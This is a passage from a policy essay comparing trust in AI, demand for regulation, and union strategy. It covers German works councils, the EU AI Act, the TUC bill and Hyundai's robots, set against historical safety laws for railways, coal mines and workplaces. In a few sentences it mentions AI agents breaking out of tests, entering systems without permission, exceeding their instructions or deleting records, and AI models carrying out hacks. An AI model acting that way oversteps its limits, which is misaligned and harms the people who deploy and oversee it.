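Online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss people who are older, rural or less educated. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne survey were disproportionately urban and well educated. Suppose an online panel can reach only 40% of a country's adults, and 80% of those it can reach trust AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. The survey would report 80%, but the national figure would be 62%. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between advanced and emerging economies remained after they controlled for age and education,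 but those controls do not correct for living in a city or having a good internet connection.

People in some countries are also more inclined to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. This habit would inflate both trust and worry, so it cannot explain why China and Indonesia combined the highest levels of excitement about AI with nervousness below 50% in the 2025 Ipsos survey.

Censorship is harder to rule out. In the Melbourne survey, between 65% and 90% of people in Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China had at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI. Norwegians can safely criticize their government to a pollster, but Saudis may not feel that they can. Morning Consult asked about ChatGPT, which is a less sensitive subject, but its ranking does not include China.

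### Trust and the demand for rules

If distrust created demand for regulation everywhere, people in the least trusting countries should be the most likely to favor protection. A 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google asked people whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, or to protect affected industries through regulation. Stanford HAI reports the results, shown here for six countries alongside two measures of trust.

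| | Trust own government to regulate AI (2025) | Net trust in ChatGPT (2026) | Would put protecting industries first (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 18 | 44% |
| Britain | 39% | 11 | 46% |
| South Korea | 46% | 47 | 30% |
| Brazil | 48% | 56 | 38% |
| Germany | 49% | 22 | 37% |
| India | 65% | 73 | 54% |

Indians trusted ChatGPT and their government the most, but they were also the most likely to want industries protected. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, but people can clearly trust AI and still want the state to limit its effects. The differences between countries matter more than the levels of support, because Google had an interest in the answer and medical advances are an appealing alternative to regulation. The question is also closer to job protection than to frontier safety.

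In the conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules developed by governments to rules developed by technology firms. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

The relationship between income and support for AI regulation may depend on how researchers combine countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 54% of people with high incomes thought AI regulation was necessary, compared with 72% to 75% of everyone else, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that support rose with income. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people within the same country, whereas Gillespie and colleagues pooled all 47 countries. If people who described their income as high were concentrated in countries like India, where trust in AI is high, that could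 explain the difference. The pooled result therefore does not show that poorer workers want regulation more than richer people in the same country do.

Survey results from Germany give little support to the idea that passing a law reassures people. The share of Germans who considered existing AI rules adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, the largest fall among the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both years. The EU adopted its AI Act between the two surveys. However, most of the Act's duties did not yet apply by the second survey, and many Germans may not have heard of it, since 83% of people across the 47 countries surveyed knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country.

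### German works councils

German employees can elect a works council to represent them in dealings with their employer, separately from any union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Much workplace software records what its users do, so this right covers many AI systems.

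A 2021 reform in Germany made it easier for works councils to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess an AI system. The German Trade Union Confederation wanted broader rights and published its own draft of a new works constitution law in 2022.

A case in Hamburg shows the limits of these rights. An employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT through personal accounts, and the works council asked the labor court to stop the practice. The court refused in January 2024 because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts and so could not use them for monitoring. The case did not depend on whether OpenAI had tested the model properly, and German law gives works councils no say over such testing.

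### European unions and the AI Act

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents national union federations in Brussels, thought the AI Act did too little for workers. In December 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, it called for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work. It wanted people to stay in control of decisions about workers, and unions to have a role before employers introduced such systems.

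The AI Act provides some of this protection. It treats AI used to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor workers as high-risk, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and lets member states pass laws more favorable to workers. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

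Platform workers, such as delivery riders who get their orders through an app, gained more. Under a 2024 directive, only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive gave EU governments until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general. Such rules would bring the ETUC closer to its original demand.

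Even the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, the best candidate, are weak evidence that strong unions help produce frontier safety rules. The ETUC's proposed directive dealt with how employers use AI. Legislators developed the duties for frontier models separately, mainly after ChatGPT had shown what general-purpose models could do. Unions had reason to welcome a law that covered both workplace AI and frontier models, but they concentrated on the workplace provisions.

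### The British unions' draft bill

In April 2024, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, published a complete draft law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. It would require employers to assess the risks of AI systems that make important decisions about workers, and to consult staff before using them. Workers could demand an explanation of a decision and have a person reconsider it, and they would be protected against unfair dismissal by AI. The committee that advised on the draft included the technology industry's trade association, so the TUC evidently wanted a bill that could pass.

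Parliament did not include the TUC bill's provisions in the Employment Rights Act 2025, the Labour government's main law on workers' rights. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had also promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The TUC's bill contained no such rules. By early 2026, Britain had enacted neither the TUC's bill nor the rules Labour had promised.

The British public already wanted AI regulated. TechRound reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. The institute campaigns for stronger oversight, but question wording alone cannot explain such a large majority. Despite this distrust and demand for rules, neither the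 unions nor the supporters of frontier regulation had secured a law.

### Hyundai's robots

In January 2026, Hyundai presented plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its factories. The company's South Korean union responded that not a single robot would enter a workplace without an agreement between labor and management. President Lee Jae-myung disagreed, arguing that society could not avoid such technology and had to adapt to it.

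Hyundai planned to introduce the robots first at its plant in the US state of Georgia, in 2028, so the union was bargaining over them years before its members might encounter any. A labor law that took effect in March 2026 strengthened the union's position by letting Korean unions legally strike over more business decisions. Public opinion may help the union less, since South Koreans were among the least likely to put protecting industries ahead of innovation.

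Google DeepMind had agreed to work with Boston Dynamics on the AI models for Atlas, so the dispute linked factory workers to a frontier developer more directly than usual. The union still addressed its demand to Hyundai, because Hyundai decides who works on its assembly lines. A union victory would have produced an agreement about jobs at one company.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect in the same month as the Hyundai robot dispute. The dispute came too late to influence the law, and the union did not ask for stricter duties on Google DeepMind.

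### What 33 parliaments say about AI and work

These cases could be exceptions, but national politicians also show little interest in connecting work with frontier safety. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, published in September 2026, the political scientists Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation in many languages, found 19,411 speeches, and used a language model to identify the 5,317 that linked AI to work.

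The model also recorded whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done. Its input omitted the speaker's party because that information might have biased its answers. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model and the person agreed 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. Agreement fell to 85.8% on a set of speeches chosen to be difficult, so the broad totals are more reliable than fine distinctions.

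The share of parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to 0.6%, but they remain rare.

Support for AI adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers proposed, followed by regulation or restriction (21.8%), training (20.6%) and compensation for workers who lose out (2.3%). A looser analysis found that 36.1% of the talk of regulation concerned copyright and the creative industries, and 27.2% concerned safeguards against job losses. Only 13.0%, or about 3% of all the responses, concerned algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight, the subjects on which European unions have campaigned hardest.

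The remaining 23.7% of the discussion of regulation was about rules that would not hold back innovation. Some of this may have touched on frontier models, but none of the four topics was about severe harm from them. The study excluded speeches about AI that were unrelated to work, so it does not measure how often parliaments discuss frontier safety in general. It also ended before Amodei and other company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026.

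Unions usually need a party to take up their demands, so differences between parties matter to them. Radical-left parties presented AI as a threat to work in about nine out of ten speeches with a clear view, and mostly wanted regulation. Social democrats, the traditional allies of unions in much of Europe, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but leaned towards adoption and investment. Radical-right parties talked about AI much as the mainstream right did, even though earlier research found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for the radical right.

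Governing parties were also more favorable to adoption than opposition parties of the same kind. A union that helps its allies win an election may find them more interested in investment than in limits, though Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that taking office changes a party's position.

### Why stronger representation leads to workplace rules

Worker representatives in all four cases asked for control over how employers use AI. The simplest explanation is that their legal powers apply only to employers. A works council can delay a monitoring program and a Korean union can strike over robots, but neither can make OpenAI or Google DeepMind test a model differently. Even representatives who are very worried about frontier models will get more for their members by using the powers they have.

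Those powers may also reduce the pressure for new laws. A German office worker who distrusts her company's new software can complain to her works council, while an American without a union has to hope for legislation. Survey data from rich countries in 2024 fit this idea. In countries with more generous welfare states, people who feared losing their job to AI were less likely to support expanding any given form of social protection. Robot taxes were an exception, perhaps because the welfare state offers nothing similar. Frontier safety rules might be another exception, because works council agreements don't replace them, but the survey did not cover such rules.

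Countries with stronger unions do not consistently have stronger rules for frontier AI. About 22% of British employees belong to a union, roughly twice the American share, but California and New York passed frontier safety laws before Britain did. The European Union has both strong unions and the strictest rules for frontier models, though those rules were not the unions' main demand. This comparison covers too few places to rule out a small effect, and unions may help by electing parties that are more willing to regulate business.

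Workplace bargaining could still put some pressure on AI developers. If enough works councils refused to approve AI agents for payroll departments until suppliers showed how often the agents had exceeded their instructions in tests, developers would have a commercial reason to run such tests and publish the results. The pressure would be strongest for failures that an employer would notice, such as an agent deleting payroll records. It would be much weaker for a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because that ability would not affect the payroll.

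## Railways, mines and factories: when workers' distrust led to safety law

German and South Korean workers have used their bargaining rights to influence how employers use AI, but this does not change the developers' own safety work. American workers have sometimes won protections that extend beyond a single employer. Workers who did not trust companies to protect them helped bring about federal laws that forced railroads (1893), coal companies (1969) and most private employers (1970) to reduce physical danger, though their unions often joined the campaigns late.

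### Brakemen and the coupler law of 1893

In the 1880s, brakemen on American freight trains stepped between moving cars to join them by hand, and slowed trains by turning brakes on top of the cars. People often judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893, one in nine trainmen was injured and one in 115 died.

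These accidents cost the railroads little. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* explains that courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, if a fellow employee had caused the accident, or if he was partly at fault. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of fatal accidents led to any payment, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

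Safer equipment was available by the late 1880s. Automatic couplers joined cars without a man between them, and a new air brake let the engineer slow a long freight train from the locomotive. Both also made railroads more productive, but in 1888 fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. Railroads exchanged cars, so a company that converted its own would still have had to couple them to other companies' old ones. Each company therefore had a reason to wait for the rest, like AI developers who say they cannot slow down alone.

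Lorenzo Coffin, a farmer who became an Iowa railroad commissioner, campaigned for years to make the equipment compulsory. A biographical note printed with his *Safety Appliances on the Railroads* credits him with both Iowa's law and the federal one. The unions' role is disputed. *Invention & Technology* calls the railroad brotherhoods "surprisingly passive", while BLET, the engineers' union, says its early brotherhood was the leading advocate of safety. BLET has an obvious interest in claiming credit, but the two accounts may describe different years. *Invention & Technology* is discussing the 1880s, and MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* says that by 1893 the unions and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, were both urging Congress to act.

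No single disaster explains the timing. The commission's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, showed how dangerous coupling and braking were. States had also passed conflicting safety laws, which led part of the industry to prefer a federal standard. AI companies now make the same complaint about state laws, but Congress responded to the railroads by imposing a binding safety requirement.

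From 1898, the law barred railroads from using a car in interstate traffic unless workers could couple and uncouple it without going between the cars. Trains also needed enough power brakes for the engineer to control their speed. Each violation carried a $100 fine, and a worker hurt by illegal equipment could no longer be denied compensation just because he had known of the danger. The commission granted extensions, so the law did not take full effect until August 1900.

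| Year | Trainmen | Killed while coupling | Injured while coupling | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 35 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 20 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11 |

The injury rate, calculated from McDonald's figures, fell by 77% in fifteen years. The law does not explain the whole decline, because much of it came in 1894, four years before the deadline, when railroads were already installing couplers and employed 11% fewer trainmen, probably because they were running fewer trains. The law did greatly reduce one hazard, but the job remained very dangerous. Deaths of trainmen from all causes fell only from 8.5 per 1,000 in 1889 to 7.4 in 1901, according to Aldrich.

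### Farmington and the black lung strike

On November 20, 1968, an explosion at a Consolidation Coal mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Americans watched the aftermath on national television. Tony Boyle, president of the United Mine Workers, angered many of his members by defending the company, as Cook recounts in the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

Miners already had reasons to distrust their union's leaders. After the Second World War, the union had made a pact with the larger coal operators that let them mechanize freely. According to Barbara Ellen Smith, in *Digging Our Own Graves* (2020), this led to high unemployment and to death and disability from black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. Most doctors did not accept black lung as an occupational illness, but the doctors I. E. Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells toured the coalfields and told miners that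 it was.

In February 1969, West Virginia miners began a strike that their union initially opposed. *Liberalism at Work*, a history of federal workplace safety regulation, says that 43,000 miners shut down the state's mines for three weeks and marched on the capitol to demand compensation for black lung. The state made the disease eligible for compensation that year. Congressman Ken Hechler paid to bring hundreds of miners and Farmington widows to protest in Washington, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act*.

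President Nixon signed the federal act on December 30, 1969. It required four inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines, and let inspectors close unsafe mines. It also limited coal dust and set up compensation for miners with black lung.

The death rates below come from the official counts in *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, published by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration.

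| Years | Coal mining deaths | Deaths per 100,000 miners per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | 1,902 | 168 |
| 1961–1965 | 1,368 | 174 |
| 1966–1970 | 1,229 | 176 |
| 1971–1975 | 757 | 88 |
| 2021–2025 | 49 | 15 |

Fewer miners died during the 1960s mainly because there were fewer miners, and the death rate did not improve. The rate then halved within five years of the act. Part of that drop comes from a change in counting, because the number of miners includes office workers from 1973 on. But the rate for 1971 and 1972, before that change, was 111, already 37% lower than in the previous five years. New technology may also have helped, but the timing of the drop, after fifteen years without progress, makes it likely that the law saved many lives.

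Black lung also declined, but not permanently. In the early 1970s it affected about a third of miners with more than 25 years underground, and by the 1990s it was becoming rare. *A Scourge Returns* describes how doctors began to see more severe cases again in the early 2000s. A dust limit is hard to enforce if miners cannot safely complain, and Smith attributes the disease's return partly to the union's weakness in coalfields where most miners are no longer members.

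### Chemical workers, steelworkers and the 1970 act

Most American workers still had no federal protection of this kind. Some of the strongest resistance to seeking it came from the labor movement. According to *Liberalism at Work*, the AFL-CIO did not make safety its first priority until 1970, when some bill was certain to pass. The United Steelworkers had received evidence that fumes from coke ovens caused cancer but did not act on it.

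A few union staff members changed this. Tony Mazzocchi of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers held conferences around the country where workers described what they were breathing, then brought some of them to testify before Congress. Jack Sheehan lobbied for the Steelworkers, and George Taylor of the AFL-CIO worked with public health officials. Mazzocchi recalled telling labor lobbyists that "in the absence of public pressure, you're not gonna get anywhere" (quoted in Leopold, 2007).

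The threat of losing office gave the Steelworkers' president, I. W. Abel, a more personal reason to take up the cause. In 1968, a little-known staff lawyer ran against him and won more than 40% of the vote. Abel had few victories on pay to offer his members, so he turned to workplace safety and pollution, a hazard he had neglected when evidence was the only reason to act.

Scientists and consumer advocates helped show that this was more than a union demand. Ralph Nader and Irving Selikoff, who studied asbestos disease, testified for the bill. More than a hundred labor, consumer, religious and environmental groups formed a coalition in 1968. Environmental Action later published a letter from prominent scientists, who argued that the hazards workers faced "affect the entire population".

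Historians disagree about what led to federal worker safety law. In *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, Donnelly (1982) argues that neither union lobbying nor environmentalists put worker safety on the agenda. He found only seven articles on the subject in The New York Times in 1967, the year officials drafted the first bill. He credits unrest among ordinary workers, who were defying both employers and union officials. In 1965, 12,000 Teamsters in Philadelphia walked out after a company fired four men for refusing work they considered dangerous, and ignored their union president's order to return. President Johnson needed such workers' votes in 1968, and Nixon wanted them later.

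One weakness in Donnelly's evidence is that, by his own count, no more than 1.6% of strikes in any year of the 1960s were over safety. Many of the disputes he describes mixed safety with other grievances. The rival accounts are also more compatible than he allows. Unrest can explain why two presidents wanted a bill, and the coalition can explain why Congress passed a fairly strong one. Nixon's weaker version came within two votes of replacing it in the Senate, so even slight outside pressure could have decided the outcome.

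The Occupational Safety and Health Act, signed on December 29, 1970, let the Labor Department set safety standards and inspect workplaces without warning. It required employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, and let workers request inspections. Congress dropped a provision that would have let the Secretary of Labor close a plant where workers were in imminent danger.

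The effect of the Occupational Safety and Health Act is harder to isolate than that of the coal law because deaths from work injuries had been falling for decades before it passed. According to CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, they fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 4 in 1997. Enforcement was also sometimes weak. The first citation under the act went to an Allied Chemical plant in West Virginia where mercury lay in pools on the floor. The company paid $1,000, and Leopold reports that workers there were still breathing mercury vapor five years later.

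The act did make unions more attentive to safety. In 1963–64, 5% of the major union contracts that the government sampled provided for cooperation with management on safety. A decade later, 44% did, according to Donnelly.

### Who would bear the harm from frontier AI

In all three industries, the people at greatest risk worked for the companies that created the danger. A coal miner in 1968 had about a 1 in 430 chance of dying at work that year, which was reason enough to strike. A severe accident with a frontier model would harm the public at large. If there is a 1% chance each year of an AI accident that kills 1,000 Americans, each person's annual risk is about 1 in 34 million, too small to make anyone give up a day's pay. If the accident would instead kill a tenth of the population, the risk is 1 in 1,000, closer to the miner's. Self-interest could therefore motivate AI workers who expect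 a catastrophe that large, but it would give them no more reason to organize than anyone else has.

Miners could also force a response by stopping coal production. The workers with the most comparable power over an AI developer are its own staff and the electricians who build its data centers, and both groups earn their living from its growth.

There is some precedent for a union defending the public. In 1948, fumes from a smelter in Donora, Pennsylvania, killed twenty residents and made thousands ill. The Steelworkers later supported the Clean Air Act of 1963 and held a national conference on air pollution in 1969. Sheehan said that what they learned from clean air legislation made the 1970 workplace act possible. But steelworkers lived near the mills, so they were protecting their own families too. Unions would have a similar reason to support frontier safety rules if they expected their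 members to be among the first victims, as hospital staff might be in an AI-driven cyberattack.

### Counting harm that has not happened

Coupling accidents injured thousands of railway workers a year, so regulators could show the size of the problem and check whether the law was working. Frontier AI safety rules address events that may never have happened. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of a decade without one would rise only from 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked, and opponents could cite them as proof that it was unnecessary.

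Less serious failures, such as AI agents breaking out of tests or getting into systems without permission, are easier to count. Publishing these counts regularly could serve some of the same purpose as the railroad commission's statistics. SB 53's incident reports can't serve that purpose because they are confidential.

Black lung shows how much a count of harm depends on how the harm is defined. Many doctors recognized only a narrow form of the disease that was visible on X-rays, and they rarely considered it disabling. Miners and sympathetic doctors fought for a broader definition, and Smith estimates that about half a million miners and widows eventually received federal compensation. The miners could cite their own breathlessness as evidence, but an electrician who doubts an AI developer's account of an incident would have to rely on outside experts with access to the company's data.

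### Safety rules and jobs

The railroad equipment threatened brakemen's jobs somewhat, since an engineer with air brakes needed less help. But railroads were expanding, and the number of trainmen rose by 57% between 1893 and 1908. Coal employment also grew after the 1969 act. Workers could therefore support both laws without widespread job losses afterward.

Employers could still make safety seem a threat to jobs. Managers at the Allied Chemical plant warned workers that complaining about mercury might close the plant, but the workers persisted, probably because the poisoning was already affecting them. Workers would have less reason to persist if an AI developer warned that a safety rule would eliminate their jobs and the harm it prevented was still hypothetical. Such a warning would be easier to believe about a cap on training than about outside audits.

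### Could AI incidents play the part of mine disasters?

One answer to these doubts is that frontier AI is already causing accidents. The 2026 hacks by OpenAI's models were widely reported, and both Dario Amodei and the head of a large teachers' union called for action soon afterwards. On this argument, a worse incident would make the danger as obvious as a mine fire.

Coal mining gives this argument only partial support, because the worst disasters did not produce the strongest laws.

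| Disaster | Deaths | Federal response |
|---|---|---|
| Monongah, West Virginia, 1907 | 362 | A research bureau, created in 1910, with no power to regulate |
| West Frankfort, Illinois, 1951 | 119 | A law full of loopholes |
| Farmington, West Virginia, 1968 | 78 | The strict act of 1969 |

Coal operators had weakened earlier bills by lobbying, according to e-WV, the West Virginia Encyclopedia. They faced much stronger opposition after Farmington, when television showed the disaster to the whole country and tens of thousands of miners stopped work. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of the strike, television and 1960s politics. But they suggest that an AI incident would do little to advance regulation unless an organized group was ready to use it. No single disaster was the main cause of the 1893 and 1970 acts, so campaigners for frontier safety rules need not wait for one.

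A disaster can also draw attention to the wrong hazard. Explosions caused 36% of deaths in bituminous coal mines in 1907, but over the century, falling roofs and walls killed more miners. The research bureau created after the Monongah disaster helped reduce explosions, but Aldrich finds only modest improvement in underground mining accidents overall between the world wars. After a major AI hack, Congress might likewise require better cybersecurity but let developers decide how to test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon.

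Mine safety improved through repeated failures over the 62 years between the Monongah explosion and the 1969 act. Each explosion was confined to one mine, so the country could recover and try again. Small AI incidents may offer the same chance to learn, provided they come before a severe one and resemble it closely enough to show what needs fixing.

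## Nuclear power, cars and automation: when labor and safety campaigners parted

Brakemen and coal miners gave up little by supporting the safety acts of 1893 and 1969, because the laws made their own work safer and did not cause widespread job losses. Unions faced a harder choice when a rule would mainly protect the public and might put their members out of work. In the 1970s, construction unions fought limits on nuclear power, and the auto workers' union, which had campaigned for clean air, joined the car makers in asking Congress for more time to comply. When machines threatened their jobs but not their lives, workers asked for pay, pensions or training, and some broke the machines.

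### Who wanted nuclear plants

Nuclear plants brought construction workers more money than other power stations did. Southern Exposure, a magazine about the American South, put labor at 35% to 40% of the cost of a nuclear plant, compared with 25% for a coal plant. The crews on a single reactor could earn $400 million. *They Reach an Audience We Do Not* (Gibson, 2014), a history of relations between unions and environmentalists, cites an estimate that a large nuclear plant took 5,295 person-years to build, 22% more than a coal plant of the same size. Construction crews also left before the reactor started, so most never had to worry about radiation.

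The AFL-CIO supported nuclear power throughout the 1970s. Unions with members inside the plants, such as the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, wanted stricter safety standards but not plant closures. The United Mine Workers were also protecting jobs, and opposed nuclear power from the beginning because it competed with coal. The United Auto Workers (UAW) had less to lose. It went to court in the 1950s to stop a reactor near Detroit, lost in 1961, and called for a halt to new plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

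Union members were more divided than the AFL-CIO's position suggests. According to Logan and Nelkin's *Labor and Nuclear Power* (1980), as many as 42% of union members or their relatives opposed new plants. *Labor's disenchantment with nuclear power* quotes a union official who removed a shop steward for acting on such doubts, because "we can't have our representative testifying on the quality of a contractor's work". The same article describes leaders of the sheet metal workers and laborers who still supported nuclear power but also wanted more solar power, which they expected to employ thousands of their members.

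### Proposition 15

On June 8, 1976, Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have banned new nuclear plants and forced existing ones to cut their output unless Congress removed the $560 million limit on liability for an accident and two-thirds of the state legislature found that safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) explains that the measure could have ended nuclear power in California by June 1987. Supporters called it a safety law, but opponents said its real purpose was to ban nuclear power.

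The measure lost by 67.5% to 32.5%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. Building trades unions opposed it, but the president of one local of the electrical workers' union signed the official ballot argument in favor, alongside the president of the Sierra Club. Opponents had $7 million for the campaign, and supporters had about $1 million. *California's Proposition 15*, by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, says that the campaign against the measure stressed higher costs and job losses, and that voters apparently found the measure too drastic.

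The utility had an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible because voters had a milder alternative. Six days before the vote, the legislature had enacted three bills that restricted new plants until a federal agency approved a way to dispose of the waste and other conditions were met. The bills exempted plants already running or substantially built, so they did not threaten the jobs of people working on those plants. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not preempt the waste provision, because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic and not radiation safety.

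Union leaders' support for nuclear plants did not reflect a working-class consensus. Hensler and Hensler (1979), in *Evaluating nuclear power*, surveyed more than 1,000 adults in two stages and found no strong link between social background and attitudes to nuclear power. People's opinions depended mainly on how risky they thought the plants were, and above all on whether they expected the waste to harm future generations.

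Voters in six other states rejected nuclear measures in 1976, but Ballotpedia's *Nuclear issues on the ballot* shows that Montana and Hawaii approved measures in 1978, before Three Mile Island. Neither state had a nuclear power plant, so the measures threatened few voters' jobs.

### Karen Silkwood

Nuclear workers and the public sometimes faced the same danger. Karen Silkwood, a technician at a Kerr-McGee plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma, joined her union local's bargaining committee in 1974 and began collecting evidence of health hazards. She also alleged that the company had falsified quality records for fuel rods. Leaks endangered her coworkers, and a faulty rod might have endangered people near the reactor that used it. Tony Mazzocchi's union, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, helped her take her complaints to federal officials.

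That November, tests found plutonium in her body and her apartment. Days later, she died in a car crash on her way to meet a union official and a New York Times reporter. The police thought she had fallen asleep, but an investigator for the union suspected another car had forced her off the road. Her family sued over the contamination, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that federal nuclear law did not prevent a state jury from awarding punitive damages.

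Activists later tried to build on this common interest. *Labor and the Clam*, by the New England antinuclear group Clamshell Alliance, describes a picket line the group set up at a Massachusetts plant after workers complained about frequent assignments to high-radiation jobs. The group says several hundred workers honored the picket line.

An engineer at an AI developer who reports a hidden test result might protect the public, as Silkwood tried to. But the danger would not be concentrated among the engineer's coworkers, so a union would have less reason to take up her case.

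### The auto workers change sides

The UAW is the best test of how a threat to jobs affects a union's position, because it took both sides of the same issue within a decade. In 1967, Olga Madar of its executive board told senators in Detroit that the union wanted stricter pollution laws. About a million of its members worked in the car industry, but she pointed out that they breathed the same air as everyone else. Her testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Air Pollution-1967* (1967) shows deep distrust of the car companies. They had promised California a 70% cut in exhaust hydrocarbons, yet 87% of the cars tested after more than 20,000 miles failed the state's standards. Madar thought the industry could do better but doubted that it was willing to spend the money. She also dismissed warnings of economic harm, since opponents of child labor laws had made the same argument.

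In 1970 the union helped pay for the first Earth Day and made nearly 750 environmental demands in contract negotiations. That year's Clean Air Act required car makers to cut exhaust pollution drastically by the 1975 models, though they did not yet know how to do it.

In April 1973, the UAW asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a delay. The union's president, Leonard Woodcock, repeated General Motors' claim that the company would otherwise have to stop production, though less than two years earlier he had called such threats "the old politics of corporate irresponsibility". Time reported that the EPA gave the companies an extra year that same April.

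The approaching deadline explains the timing of the unions' retreat from environmentalism better than the recession, which Gibson considers the main cause. The recession did not begin until November 1973. Strict standards were still years away in 1967 and 1970, but by early 1973 the companies were preparing their 1975 models and could say when their factories would have to stop. The recession then made the union's position harder to reverse, because about 100,000 auto workers had lost their jobs by the mid-1970s. Woodcock was more cautious than Walter Reuther, who died in 1970, but he had supported the law at first, so the change of leader cannot fully explain the retreat.

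The union could have reason to act on General Motors' warning without trusting the company. About 400,000 UAW members worked there, so even if Woodcock had thought the chance of a shutdown was only one in ten, the expected loss would have been 40,000 jobs. Wrongly dismissing a company's threats can do a union more harm than distrusting its promises.

Nader wrote in *An Unhealthy Alliance Perhaps?* that by 1977 the union was lobbying Congress alongside General Motors for a fourth extension. He was a longtime critic of the car makers, but the Congressional Record (1977) supports his main point. Senator Donald Riegle of Michigan says there that the companies, the UAW and "the AFL" had all accepted his slower timetable. The House voted 255 to 139 for a long delay and a permanently weaker limit on nitrogen oxides (League of Conservation Voters' *Clean Air Act III* (1977)). The Senate voted 55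 to 36 for a compromise that delayed two standards by a year and kept a tighter limit on nitrogen oxides, with some exceptions (League of Conservation Voters' *Clean Air Amendments II* (1977)).

The 1970 law had worked better than the companies' warnings suggested it could. Riegle himself said that car makers had cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 83%. Senator Edmund Muskie replied that the companies would not have developed the catalytic converter without a law that required more than existing technology could deliver.

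Environmental rules also threatened fewer jobs than many workers feared. Gibson cites an EPA count of just over 32,000 jobs lost nationwide in about ten years to plant closures for environmental reasons. An AFL-CIO department investigated 39 closures that companies had blamed on such rules and concluded that the rules had caused none of them. Yet in a 1975 survey, only 39% of blue-collar respondents put cleaning up the environment ahead of keeping some old plants open, compared with 49% of white-collar respondents.

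The UAW still supported some safety rules. In June 1977, its new president, Douglas Fraser, backed a rule requiring cars to protect people automatically in crashes, such as with airbags. Car workers could install airbags without risking a shutdown.

### Machines that threatened only jobs

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire, most of the knitting frames they attacked were a familiar kind. The knitters objected to masters who used them to make shoddy stockings, paid less than the customary rates and hired people who had not served an apprenticeship. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked newer machines that did their work. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot".

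Some knitters also promoted a bill in 1812 to regulate the quality of their goods and how masters paid them. It passed the House of Commons but failed in the House of Lords. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death the same year. The Luddites plainly distrusted the masters, but they were defending their wages and trade, not asking for safer machines.

Longshoremen on the American West Coast had a strong union and got a better deal. Their leaders had concluded that they could not resist new machinery indefinitely. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could introduce labor-saving devices and no longer had to hire unnecessary men. In return, they agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed a minimum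 weekly income and supported benefits such as early retirement.

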